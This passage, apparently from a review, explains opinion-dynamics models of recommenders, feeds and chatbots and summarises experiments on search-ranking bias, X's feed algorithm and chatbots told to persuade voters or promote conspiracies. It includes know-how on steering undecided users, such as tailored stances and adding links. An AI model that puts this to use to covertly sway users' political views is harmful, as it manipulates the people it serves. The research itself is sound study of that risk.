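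The two policies differed much more in a network with one radical user, who held the extreme opinion 0 and never changed it. The other five users started between 0.59 and 0.83 and were not very stubborn. None of them listened to the radical, but both recommenders still moved them towards the radical's opinion because the radical's clicks counted as much as anyone's. The planning recommender scored 57% better on engagement cost and caused a 24.9% greater average shift. It could not move the radical, so it moved the others until one recommendation suited everybody. Sprenger and colleagues doubt that a real platform could achieve the full gain from planning, since it would have to know how stubborn the radical was.

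Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, ask how much weight a designer can safely put on engagement. Their recommender gives each user a separate stance on each topic. It is rewarded when the stance and the user's opinion have the same sign, and more so as either becomes more extreme. It is penalised for polarisation, for moving opinions away from where they would settle without it, for strong recommendations, and for treating neighbouring users differently.

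A case with one user and one topic shows how the reward can go wrong. Let the user's opinion without the recommender be 0, and let the cost at each moment be

−exu + kx² + ru²,

where e is the weight on engagement, k combines the penalties for polarisation and for deviation, and r is the penalty for strong recommendations. For a given opinion x, the cheapest stance is u = ex/(2r), which leaves a cost of (k − e²/4r)x². If e² is less than 4kr, extreme opinions are costly. If e² is greater, the cost falls as the user becomes more extreme, so the recommender has an incentive to push them further. With k = r = 1, the incentive reverses at e = 2. Mariano and Frasca's general condition has the same form, with the smallest penalties set against the largest engagement weight.

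*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), their longer treatment, describes five ways in which the design can fail outside the safe region:

- An optimal policy exists, but opinions grow without limit under it.
- The cost has a lower limit that no policy reaches, so for any policy there is a better one.
- The cost is insensitive to some changes in opinion, so the optimal policy lets them grow.
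- After the designer takes account of users' inner beliefs, a suitable correction exists, but opinions remain unstable.
- No constant correction for those beliefs exists.

The third failure can occur, for example, when the cost simplifies to (u − ηx)², where u is the recommendation and x is the user's current opinion. The cost stays at zero if the recommender always recommends ηx. If η is above 2 plus a term for how strongly the topics affect each other, each recommendation then makes the opinion more extreme, which makes the next recommendation more extreme too.

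Opinions can diverge like this only because Mariano and Frasca place no limits on stances. In the node model, stances must stay between −1 and +1, and averaging keeps everyone's position within that range. On a bounded scale, the recommender still has an incentive to make users more extreme, but opinions can't grow without limit. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) also finds instability and amplification in deliberately simplified feedback models, and cautions against concluding that real systems are simple.

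Undecided people may be especially susceptible to a personalised feed. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated a feed like TikTok's, where users can like, dislike or ignore an item, and the time they spend watching depends on their opinion. Populations that started neutral were more likely to become polarised, while those already polarised did not become more so. In the linear model, a recommender with a single fixed stance could not split a neutral group like this, because it pushes everyone in the same direction.

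### When users reject distant opinions

The linear model assumes that a user gives the recommender the same weight whatever it recommends. Confirmation bias suggests otherwise, since people tend to favour opinions close to their own. Sprenger and colleagues let it affect what users click on, but not how much an item influences them. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, let it affect the influence itself. In their model, a recommendation u contributes

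ψ = u · exp(−α(u − x)²)

to the next opinion of a user at x. The contribution is u if the user already agrees, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. A larger α means that users accept a narrower range of recommendations. The user's next opinion is a weighted average of ψ and their contacts' opinions, and the recommender's target is for everyone to reach +1.

If the recommender broadcasts the same opinion u to everyone, a group that agrees on an opinion x stays there when x = u · exp(−α(u − x)²). One solution is always x = u, where the group has adopted the broadcast opinion. For α above 2, two more solutions appear when u exceeds a threshold, which is 0.7835 at α = 4. Of these two, the one further from u is stable.

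A stronger broadcast can move undecided users much less than a weaker one. If they all start at 0, with α = 4, a broadcast of 0.5 eventually brings them to 0.5, but a broadcast of 0.9 leaves them at about 0.05 because they reject most of it. They would have to start above roughly 0.55 to reach 0.9. In simulations with 20 users, Grünter and colleagues also saw opinions move away from a strong broadcast when the starting opinions were not favourable enough.

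A recommender that tailors its stance to each user avoids this trap. The best stance is always somewhat ahead of the user's current opinion. For a user at 0 with α = 4 it is about 0.35, and it rises as the user moves, reaching +1 once they are at 0.875. Grünter and colleagues prove that this policy brings every user to the target as fast as possible from any starting point. It requires only the user's current opinion and α. If α is uncertain, designing for the narrowest plausible range of acceptance still works, but more slowly. Overestimating how open users are can make the policy fail.

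The way the model treats rejected messages limits what we can conclude from it. A rejected message contributes 0, so it pulls the user towards neutrality instead of leaving them where they were. This pull traps the group at 0. If rejected messages had no effect, the group would slowly move to 0.9.

Second, the model has no people with fixed opinions. In the linear model, such a network has h = 1, so the recommender would win there too. The result for tailored stances therefore doesn't show that a recommender can overcome human voters. Using ψ as the chatbot's contribution in the Ana and Ben network, with α = 4 and w = 0.2, gives a very different picture:

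| Chatbot's policy | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.333 | −0.333 |
| +1 to both, linear model | 0.619 | 0.048 |
| +1 to both, confirmation bias | 0.324 | −0.270 |
| Best tailored stances towards +, confirmation bias | 0.422 | −0.210 |

Broadcasting +1 now leaves Ana slightly less favourable to + than she would be without the chatbot. Even the best tailored stances can't flip Ben's advice. By symmetry, Ana's lowest reachable position is 0.210, so her range is 0.21 wide, compared with 0.67 in the linear model. If users reject distant opinions in this way, the linear bounds greatly overstate how much the chatbot can influence Ana and Ben. The bounds are still useful as upper limits, because ψ never exceeds 1 in size, so the chatbot can't have more effect than a fully accepted stance of −1 or +1.

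### Users who limit their own consumption

Users can also respond by consuming less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a single user who is influenced by a recommendation only after clicking on it. Without a click, the user drifts back towards their first opinion. Someone who always clicks settles between their first opinion and the recommendation. Someone who steadily cuts down to nothing returns to their first opinion, and someone who cuts down only after drifting too far ends up no further from it than the limit they chose.

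Other people make this defence less effective. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) places one such reactive user in a network where everyone else always clicks. The user lowers their probability of clicking whenever their opinion drifts beyond the tolerance. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that this probability falls to zero if constant clicking would have pushed the user past the tolerance and the user doesn't influence the others. The recommender then no longer affects the user directly, but it still affects them through their contacts.

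The size of the remaining effect depends on the weights. Suppose everyone starts at −1 and the platform always recommends +1. In some of the simulations, users who click give a weight of 0.4 to their first opinion, 0.1 to their contacts and 0.5 to the recommendation. With those weights, users who always click settle at about 0.11 and the reactive user settles at about −0.78, so quitting prevents most but not all of the drift.

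Ana and Ben have no first opinions to return to, so quitting the chatbot protects them less. If Ben stops using it while Ana continues, his h falls from 1/3 to 1/8. With the chatbot at +1, he ends at −0.25 in the linear model. His advice is − again, but −0.25 is still closer to + than the −0.333 he would have reached if neither of them had used the chatbot.

Users who quit also lose content they value. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh show that cutting down leaves a user better off if they care enough about keeping their initial opinion relative to what they gain from the content. The platform has little reason to respond to a single such user. In a simulation with 99 users who always clicked and one who was reactive, the overall click rate barely changed.

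This strategy works poorly for undecided people. Users have to notice that they have drifted from their first opinion, and Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that they give that opinion at least as much weight as their contacts' opinions. Someone like Ben, who takes his position entirely from others, has no first opinion to compare with.

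## What happens when the recommender learns from its users or chooses whom they hear?

A chatbot's answers depend partly on text written by people, including some of its own users, so its stance depends on users' opinions. A feed decides whose posts each user sees. This changes the arrows of the social graph, so the feed can shift users' opinions without expressing one of its own. A model with a fixed recommender stance and a fixed network can't represent either process.

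### A recommender that learns from its users

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an "AI aggregator" to the DeGroot model to study what people end up agreeing on. In their model, n people try to learn an unknown number. Each person starts with a noisy but unbiased estimate, and nobody receives outside information after that. People then repeatedly average one another's estimates, with person i giving weight T_ij to person j. Nobody is stubborn, so everyone eventually agrees, with or without the aggregator.

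Three quantities describe the aggregator:

- The training weight α_i is person i's share of the training data. These weights add up to 1, and they may be unequal because some groups post more or because a platform reweights its data.
- The adoption weight β_i is how much person i relies on the aggregator's output. It is the same as the attention weight w used above.
- The refresh parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old output that carries over to the next round. A low ρ means fast updating.

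The aggregator's output a and each person's opinion p_i then follow

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ_i α_i p_i(t)

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) Σ_j T_ij p_j(t) + β_i a(t).

The engagement-seeking recommender of Sprenger and colleagues also passed users' opinions back to them, but it weighted all users equally and stored no information from earlier rounds.

Both equations fit into one augmented matrix, whose first row and column belong to the aggregator:

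| | Aggregator | People |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator | ρ | (1 − ρ)α |
| People | β | (I − Diag(β))T |

Every row adds up to 1, so the matrix describes a random walk. From the aggregator, the walk stays put with probability ρ and otherwise jumps to a person chosen according to the training weights. From person i, it goes to the aggregator with probability β_i. The walk always leaves the aggregator again, whereas it would stay at a recommender with a fixed stance. The relevant quantity is therefore the long-run share of time the walk spends at each node, rather than an absorption probability.

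Acemoglu and colleagues use those shares to derive the consensus:

p** = (α + zT)p(0) / (1 + Σ_i z_i), where z = (1 − ρ)α[I − (I − Diag(β))T]⁻¹.

The entry z_i is the time the walk spends at person i per unit of time at the aggregator. The aggregator's first output is the α-weighted average of the starting opinions. By then, people have averaged once among themselves, so T appears in the formula.

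### Ana and Ben with a chatbot trained on Ana

Suppose Ana and Ben have no voters to listen to. Ana starts at +0.5 and Ben at −0.5, and each gives equal weight to their own current opinion and the other's. Without a chatbot, they both reach 0 after one round, and each person's starting opinion has a weight of 1/2 in the consensus. Now suppose a chatbot trains only on Ana, with an adoption weight of 0.2 for both users and ρ = 0.5.

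| Round | Ana | Ben | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.153 |
| Limit | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

After one round, Ana and Ben agree, and their opinions no longer show what each of them thought at the start. The chatbot's output still reflects Ana's starting opinion, and both users now hear that output.

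The random walk gives the exact weights. It stays at the chatbot for two rounds on average, then moves to Ana and spends an average of three rounds at Ana and two at Ben before returning to the chatbot. The long-run shares are therefore 2/7 for the chatbot, 3/7 for Ana and 2/7 for Ben. The chatbot's first output is entirely Ana's opinion, while the two people's opinions after one round are half Ana's and half Ben's. Ana's weight in the consensus is 2/7 + (5/7)(1/2) = 9/14, up from 1/2, and both users shift by 1/7. The chatbot has no goal in this example, and the shift comes only from whose opinions it trained on.

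For other values of β and ρ, Ana's weight is 1/2 + β/[2(β + 1 − ρ)]. It rises as users rely more on the chatbot. It also rises as the chatbot updates more slowly, from 0.59 at ρ = 0.1 to 0.83 at ρ = 0.9, because a slow chatbot keeps repeating Ana's first opinion long after her opinion has changed.

Refresh speed affects the outcome only because nobody in this example has a fixed opinion. If we restore Ana's + voter and Ben's − voter, with the weights from the previous section, the effect of the chatbot's old output eventually fades at any refresh speed. The chatbot's stance settles at Ana's position, and Ana and Ben end at 0.429 and −0.143, compared with 0.333 and −0.333 without the chatbot. If the chatbot trained only on the + voter, its stance would be +1, and Ana and Ben would end at 0.619 and 0.048, the same positions they would reach with a chatbot built to promote +. We therefore can't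 tell from users' positions whether a company meant to promote + or just collected lopsided data.

### Learning and shifting

Acemoglu and colleagues measure the learning gap instead of shift. The learning gap is the distance between the consensus and the average of everyone's starting estimates. That average is the best estimate the group's information allows, since all the estimates are equally reliable. In the example above, the chatbot raises the learning gap from 0 to 1/7.

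A larger shift can occur with a smaller learning gap. Suppose Ana and Ben both give Ben's opinion three-quarters of their weight. Without the chatbot, they agree on −0.25, because Ben's estimate counts for too much. With the same chatbot trained on Ana, they agree on about −0.036. The shift is now 0.214, about 50% larger than before, but the learning gap has fallen from 0.25 to 0.036.

Neither number measures manipulation, since neither shows whether the steering is covert. Using the learning gap also means assuming that the question has a correct answer. This is reasonable for a question about how a policy would affect rents, but less so for whom to support as mayor. If Ana and Ben want different things, averaging their starting opinions gives them equal influence but doesn't estimate the truth.

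### Why fast updating is fragile

Even without AI, groups often give their largest faction more weight than its size warrants. Acemoglu and colleagues study a majority and a minority whose members are more likely to have links within their own faction than across factions. If the majority is twice the minority's size and links are five times as likely within a faction, the majority's estimates get about 76% of the weight in the consensus, though it makes up 67% of the population. An aggregator could correct this if its designer chose suitable training weights.

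The designer probably doesn't know exactly how segregated the network is or how much each group relies on AI. The main theorem therefore concerns training weights that reduce the learning gap at every level of segregation in a given range and for every pattern of adoption. No range of training weights meets this standard when ρ is below a threshold, meaning that the aggregator updates quickly, but some range does when ρ is above it. In the proof, the threshold is at least 1/2. The theorem covers strongly segregated networks. For a majority twice the size of the minority, the range of segregation levels has to start above 4 and extend past 40, where 4 means that links are four times as likely within a group. Acemoglu and colleagues describe these conditions as sufficient but not necessary.

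The consensus formula helps explain the result. As ρ approaches 1, z shrinks to 0 and the consensus approaches αp(0), which depends only on the training weights and the starting estimates. A designer who knows the group sizes can set the weights to match and come close to the best estimate for any network. With fast updating, the consensus depends much more on T and β, which the designer doesn't know. The aggregator then trains on opinions that the network has distorted and that its own output has helped shape.

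Slow updating therefore also gives the most control to someone who chooses training weights to steer people. The theorem is about whether good weights exist, not who chooses them.

Giving the minority extra weight helps at intermediate levels of segregation if adoption is low enough. It overcorrects when segregation is low, and when segregation is high, the groups have too little contact to keep the aggregator's errors in check. Giving the majority too much weight is always harmful. In the two-to-one population, any majority training share above 0.8 makes learning worse than it would be without AI, and the damage grows with segregation.

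Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with two local ones, in a setting with two topics and two groups that each have first-hand information about a different topic. Each local aggregator trains on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. At any updating speed, the local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator. Replacing them with a single global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic, because it must use the same training weights for both. For example, if the first group has 70% of the influence on the topic it knows, the second has only 30% on its own.

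This advantage depends on knowing who is informed. The chatbot trained only on Ana is also a local aggregator, and it improves learning if only Ana knows anything about the question. On a question of preference, it gives Ana extra influence for no good reason.

### A feed as a set of extra links

Feeds mostly show people one another's posts. Zhou, Garimella and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*, represent this as extra links in the Friedkin-Johnsen network. They start with two tables. X gives the share of each user's timeline that is about each topic. Y gives, for each topic, the share of the recommended posts that each user wrote. Multiplying the tables gives the share of user i's timeline that user j wrote:

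(XY)_ij = Σ_k X_ik Y_kj.

If A is the matrix of existing links, the network with the feed is

A + (CW/2n)(XY + YᵀXᵀ),

where W is the total weight of the existing links, n is the number of users, and C is the weight the feed adds as a fraction of W. The second term in the brackets makes each new link run both ways, on the reasoning that authors also adapt to their audience. The equilibrium is then

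x* = (I + L + L_X)⁻¹s,

where s lists users' first opinions. L and L_X are the Laplacian matrices of the original and added links, with each person's total link weight on the diagonal and the negative of each link's weight elsewhere.

The update is "low-rank" because a limited number of topics determines all the new links. The full link matrix for a network of 27,058 accounts has about 732 million entries, but with 100 topics, X and Y together have about 5.4 million. Zhou and colleagues calculate with X and Y directly, so they never have to write out all the new links.

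A feed can move Ben just by changing his mix of topics. Suppose it takes 0.2 of his attention, and he divides the rest equally between Ana and his − voter. Ana doesn't use the feed. The + voter writes all the posts about housing, and the − voter all those about policing. If a share y of Ben's timeline is about housing and the rest is about policing, he settles at (y − 1)/2. That is −0.5 if he sees only policing, −0.25 with an even split, and 0 if he sees only housing. Ana's opinion shifts with his, ending between 0.25 and 0.5. For Ben, the feed is equivalent to a chatbot with a stance of 2y − 1, but its operator could truthfully say that the feed only chose topics.

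The model could be used to calculate each user's shift, but Zhou and colleagues focus on how much small changes in the topic mix could reduce polarisation and disagreement. Their index adds up the squared difference between each user's opinion and the average, plus the squared difference between each pair of linked users' opinions, weighted by the strength of their link. They let each topic's share of a timeline change by up to 0.1 and set C at 0.1.

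Zhou and colleagues tested this on two networks of US political accounts on X, using data they began collecting in March 2022. The index fell to 93.44% of its previous value in the larger network and to 96.24% in the smaller one, which had 1,011 accounts. These percentages compare an adjusted feed with the original feed, not with having no feed, so they are not shifts in the sense used here. They also don't describe X's real feed, because the researchers could not obtain actual timelines. Instead, they estimated users' interests from hashtags and authors' influence from retweets, and inferred each user's first opinion from the political accounts that user followed.

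The algorithm reduced the index by showing people more controversial topics. In the larger network, a simpler method that promoted uncontroversial topics reduced the index by 0.26%, while one that promoted topics opposed to each user's opinion reduced it by 5.6%. These results follow from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which hearing an opposing opinion always pulls a person towards it. If people reject distant opinions, as in the model of Grünter and colleagues, the same change to the feed could reduce the index much less.

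### Steering a vote by adding or removing links

A platform can also suggest new contacts or hide posts from existing ones. In field experiments, covered in the next section, feeds changed whom people followed. Could a platform work out which links to change in order to swing an election?

Castiglioni, Gatti and colleagues (2019), in *Election Manipulation on Social Networks*, prove that choosing which links to add or remove to help a candidate is very hard in the worst case. In their model, messages about candidates spread from person to person with some probability at each link, and each message raises or lowers a voter's score for a candidate. The manipulator can't change the messages or their sources. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible gain in the candidate's margin. In most cases this is true even if the manipulator can change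 as many links as they like. The exception is a two-candidate race in which every source sends the same single news article, where the manipulator can add every link if the article helps their candidate or remove every link if it hurts. Knowing the best solution for a nearly identical network doesn't make the problem easier.

The main hardness result of Castiglioni and colleagues, which they call "positive for democracy", covers the worst case, so typical networks may still be easy to manipulate. The result also depends on how opinions spread. *Maximizing Influence of Leaders in Social Networks* (Zhou and Zhang, 2021) studies the DeGroot model with stubborn people on both sides, which is much closer to the voting network. The manipulator adds links between supporters of one side and undecided people. A greedy algorithm, which adds the most helpful link at each step, achieves at least 1 −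 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible rise in total opinion. A faster version with nearly the same guarantee runs on networks with more than a million people. According to the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), the greedy method has the same guarantee when the manipulator instead recruits a few people as new fixed supporters.

Ana and Ben's example shows why the greedy method works. Without a recommender, their positions are 1/3 and −1/3, which add up to 0. Linking another + voter to Ana raises the total to 0.4, but linking that voter to Ben raises it to 0.8, because Ben has further to move. Ben ends at +0.2, so this one link changes his recommendation from − to +. Once Ben has this link, linking a new + voter to Ana adds only 0.2 instead of 0.4. Zhou and Zhang prove that returns diminish in this way on every network in their model, and the greedy method's guarantee follows from that.

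When messages spread from person to person, adding links doesn't always bring diminishing returns. A message may need two new links in a row to reach a voter, and neither link helps without the other, so adding the best single link each time can miss the best plan. In the averaging model, every new link connects an undecided person directly to a supporter, so each has an effect by itself. How well computational difficulty protects undecided users therefore depends on which model describes them better. The axioms discussed later don't cover link suggestions, because they govern the advice given on a given network but not who chooses the links.

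### Using the social network to diversify a feed

A platform can affect whether people agree even if it has no candidate to promote. In *On the Impact of Social Media Recommendations on Opinion Consensus*, Auletta, Coppola and Ferraioli (2022) model a platform that shows each user whichever of −1, 0 and +1 is closest to their current opinion. A user at 0.3 sees neutral content, while a user at 0.6 sees content at +1. They analyse two groups that start with different opinions. If the platform's influence is strong and the groups start far apart, consensus is essentially impossible, and any consensus the groups do reach must be at −1, 0 or +1. If people listen mainly to their own group, the platform has little effect on the outcome, but groups that start on opposite sides still find it hard to agree.

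Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, propose a feed that uses the social network to counteract this kind of separation. The feed averages the opinions of everyone whose influence can reach the user in at most d steps, including the user, and offers the five content creators closest to that average. The user picks one. Creators also adjust their content to suit their audiences. With d = 0, the feed matches users' existing opinions.

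Schüepp and colleagues simulated 600 users and 50 creators, with an average of 11 connections per user. With d = 0, users formed distinct clusters around creators that became sharper over time. With d = 6, there was less clustering, but users were much less satisfied, meaning that they saw content further from their own opinions. The best compromise was d = 3, where clustering dropped sharply and satisfaction stayed high. The paper shows this drop in plots and doesn't give a percentage. They also ran the feed on a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, but they assigned the opinions themselves, so neither test shows how real users would respond. With an average of 21 connections per user, clustering was lower even under the feed that matched existing opinions.

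The feed reduces clustering by shifting people's positions. Suppose Ana and Ben each give it 0.2 of their attention, and it always has a post that exactly matches its target. With d = 0, each of them hears their own opinion repeated, and they settle at 1/3 and −1/3, as they would without the feed. They settle at the same positions with d = 1, because an undecided person's position is already the average of their contacts' positions. With d = 2, the target for each of them includes both voters and is 0. They then settle at 0.286 and −0.286, the same positions as with a neutral chatbot.

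## How much have recommenders moved people in experiments?

In randomised trials of rankings, feeds and chatbots, the headline results ranged from about 1 percentage point to a 39% rise in votes. Much of that range comes from differences in units and participants. The search-ranking trials specifically recruited undecided voters, whereas most of the feed and chatbot trials were not limited to undecided people and included many with firm views.

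### Search rankings

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known ranking experiments in 2015, five studies with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then researched the candidates on a mock search engine and chose again. The top results favoured one candidate for some participants and another candidate for others, while a control group saw a mixture. The US participants chose between candidates in a past Australian election, so few of them had a view beforehand.

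In the national US experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports three new experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. In the replication, support rose by 39.0%.

Both figures are percentages of the votes the favoured candidate had at the start:

rise = (votes after − votes before) / votes before

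If 100 undecided people initially split evenly, a 39% rise takes the favoured candidate from 50 votes to about 70, a gain of 19.5 percentage points. If only 30 had preferred that candidate at first, the same 39% rise would add fewer than 12 votes. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, cites shifts of up to 80% in some demographic groups. A rise from 25 votes in 100 to 45 would be an 80% shift.

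A forced choice also makes small changes of opinion look larger. Someone who moves from −0.05 to +0.05 on the scale used for Ana and Ben has hardly changed their opinion but has switched their vote. Undecided people are close to zero, so we should expect larger swings when their votes are counted than when they give ratings.

In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, only 8.6% noticed the bias, and they shifted further on average than everyone else. Those who read the results most closely may have been both more likely to notice the bias and more exposed to it, so this doesn't show that noticing bias makes people more suggestible. Epstein and colleagues found that an explicit alert cut the rise from 39.0% to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert cut it to 13.8%. People who saw alerts also spent more time on lower-ranked results.

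Only alternating the results, so that both candidates got equal prominence, removed the effect completely. Alternating might work less well outside the laboratory. A balanced ranking leaves an undecided person undecided when nobody else is influencing them, but Ana's friends influence her, and even a neutral chatbot shifted her slightly by taking her attention away from them.

The same point is the most serious criticism of mock elections, which remove almost everything that would compete with the ranking, such as friends, party loyalty and months of news coverage. In the model, the participant's random walk almost always ends at the search engine, so the absorption probability h is close to 1, compared with 1/3 for Ben. Participants also have nothing at stake when they choose between foreign politicians. The Indian experiment partly answers this criticism because it recruited real voters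 during the 2014 national election, but they too decided after one session on a mock search engine.

The experiments also don't show how long the effect lasts. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, which applies a similar method to the order of YouTube videos, acknowledges that it included no follow-up. It also argues that a single exposure may understate what a platform could do over a whole campaign. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts. In a real campaign, though, the other side would also repeat its message. The same paper replies that opponents cannot counteract an algorithm controlled by a large company. That is a fair point about the ranking itself, but voters could still hear the other side from television, canvassers or friends.

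Answer boxes and voice assistants give the user one answer instead of a ranked list. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested both, including a simulation of Amazon's Alexa, on undecided voters. It also tested whether a biased answer box adds to the effect of biased results below it. All these experiments estimate what a biased system could do, and they aren't evidence that any real search engine favours a candidate.

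### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

The strongest evidence on feeds comes from people using their own accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active US users of X through the polling company YouGov in summer 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

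About three-quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it on. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

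| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions on issues more conservative, but switching it off had no detectable effect on those opinions. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party.

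The "on" estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that start between 0.5 and 1.8 points and end between 7 and 13. The "off" estimates come from a larger group and are more precise. Their intervals, calculated from the published p-values, are roughly −1.2 to +3.1 for policy priorities, −3.6 to +1.6 for the Trump investigations and −3.9 to +2.3 for Zelensky. A small reversal is possible on each question, but a reversal as large as the original effect is very unlikely.

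Gauthier and colleagues didn't select undecided people, and they asked about the issues only at the end, so we can't tell who had a settled view beforehand. Republicans and independents seem to account for the movement, while Democrats barely changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. People may move most where their opinions are least fixed, which would explain the contrast between issues and party, but the trial didn't test this.

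In an earlier study, conducted during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The change altered how much political content these users saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

The two results are compatible because the Meta study only switched the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm changes whom people follow, and that people keep following those accounts after it is switched off. X's algorithm showed people more posts by conservatives and political activists, and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. At the end of the trial, the share of posts by conservative accounts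 was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds those people had, or would have had, than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

Ben's case shows how large the asymmetry could be. Suppose he joins a feed that promotes + and takes 0.2 of his attention. He finds a + activist through the feed, follows them, and gives them the same weight as Ana and his − voter. Ana doesn't use the feed. Ben's position rises from −0.333 to 0.385. If he then switches the feed off but keeps following the activist, he settles at 0.2, which reverses only 0.185 of the 0.718 he had moved.

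"All else equal" is ambiguous here. Ben's shift is 0.185 if we hold his current contacts fixed, but 0.718 if we compare him with a Ben who never joined the feed and so never met the activist. The larger number is the better measure of what the feed has done to him. A switch-off experiment measures the smaller one, which is the shift he would undo by leaving.

The asymmetry may have other explanations. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but the survey may have missed others, such as a stronger wish to control what they see. X in 2023 also had a different owner from Facebook in 2020, and a feed that leaned one way politically. Gauthier and colleagues point to some supporting evidence in studies that paid people to leave Facebook, which cut them off from both followed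 accounts and the algorithm. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving during the 2020 election appeared to reduce support for Trump, though that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

A chatbot can argue, answer objections and produce evidence on request. Two sets of trials published in December 2025 used chatbots for political persuasion. In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues told chatbots to support a particular candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 British political issues. They compared people who had these conversations against a control group who did not.

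The table combines their results with the election figures in Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Movement is in points on a 100-point scale.

| Trial | Sample | Whom the result covers | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, chatbot for Harris | over 2,300 across both US rows | likely Trump voters | 3.9 |
| US, chatbot for Trump | as above | likely Harris voters | 1.5 |
| Canada | 1,530 | opponents of the promoted candidate | about 10 |
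| Poland | 2,118 | opponents of the promoted candidate | about 10 |
| UK issues | 76,977 responses | everyone | 9.4 |
| UK issues | as above | people who initially disagreed | 15.2 |

Neither study's headline results include a separate figure for undecided people. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots moved opponents further than supporters, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and the UK results show a similar pattern. Averaging models predict this, because in them a person moves some fraction of the way toward the chatbot's position, and opponents start furthest from it. By this reasoning, undecided people should move more than supporters but less than opponents. The pattern is harder to explain with a model in which people ignore opinions far from their own. Part of it may be an effect of the scale, because someone who starts at 95 can't rise by more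 than 5 points.

The models persuaded people mainly through factual claims. In the UK trials, telling a model to concentrate on information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving it personal information about the user added less than a percentage point. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and that about 30% of its checkable claims would be inaccurate.

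A month later, about a third of the effect remained in the US election trial, and between 36% and 42% remained in the UK follow-up. The averaging models can produce this decay if people have some attachment to their first opinion, or if friends who never used the chatbot pull them back.

Later trials used newer models and tougher comparisons. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with competitive debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the models moved people about 5 points more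 than these experts did.

The closest chatbot equivalent to a study of undecided voters is an experiment on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about a particular theory and told a chatbot to argue either for or against it. The chatbot substantially raised belief when it argued for the theory and lowered it when it argued against, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People it argued into the theory rated it as more informative than people it argued out of the theory did. However, arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes, and a later correction undid the effect of arguing for one. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

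That is good evidence that a chatbot can push uncertain people either way, but it may not fully apply to choosing a mayor. Most conspiracy theories have a lot of evidence against them, which limits what an accurate chatbot can say in their favour, whereas there is usually an honest case for either of two candidates. Requiring accuracy would therefore do less to protect Ana and Ben.

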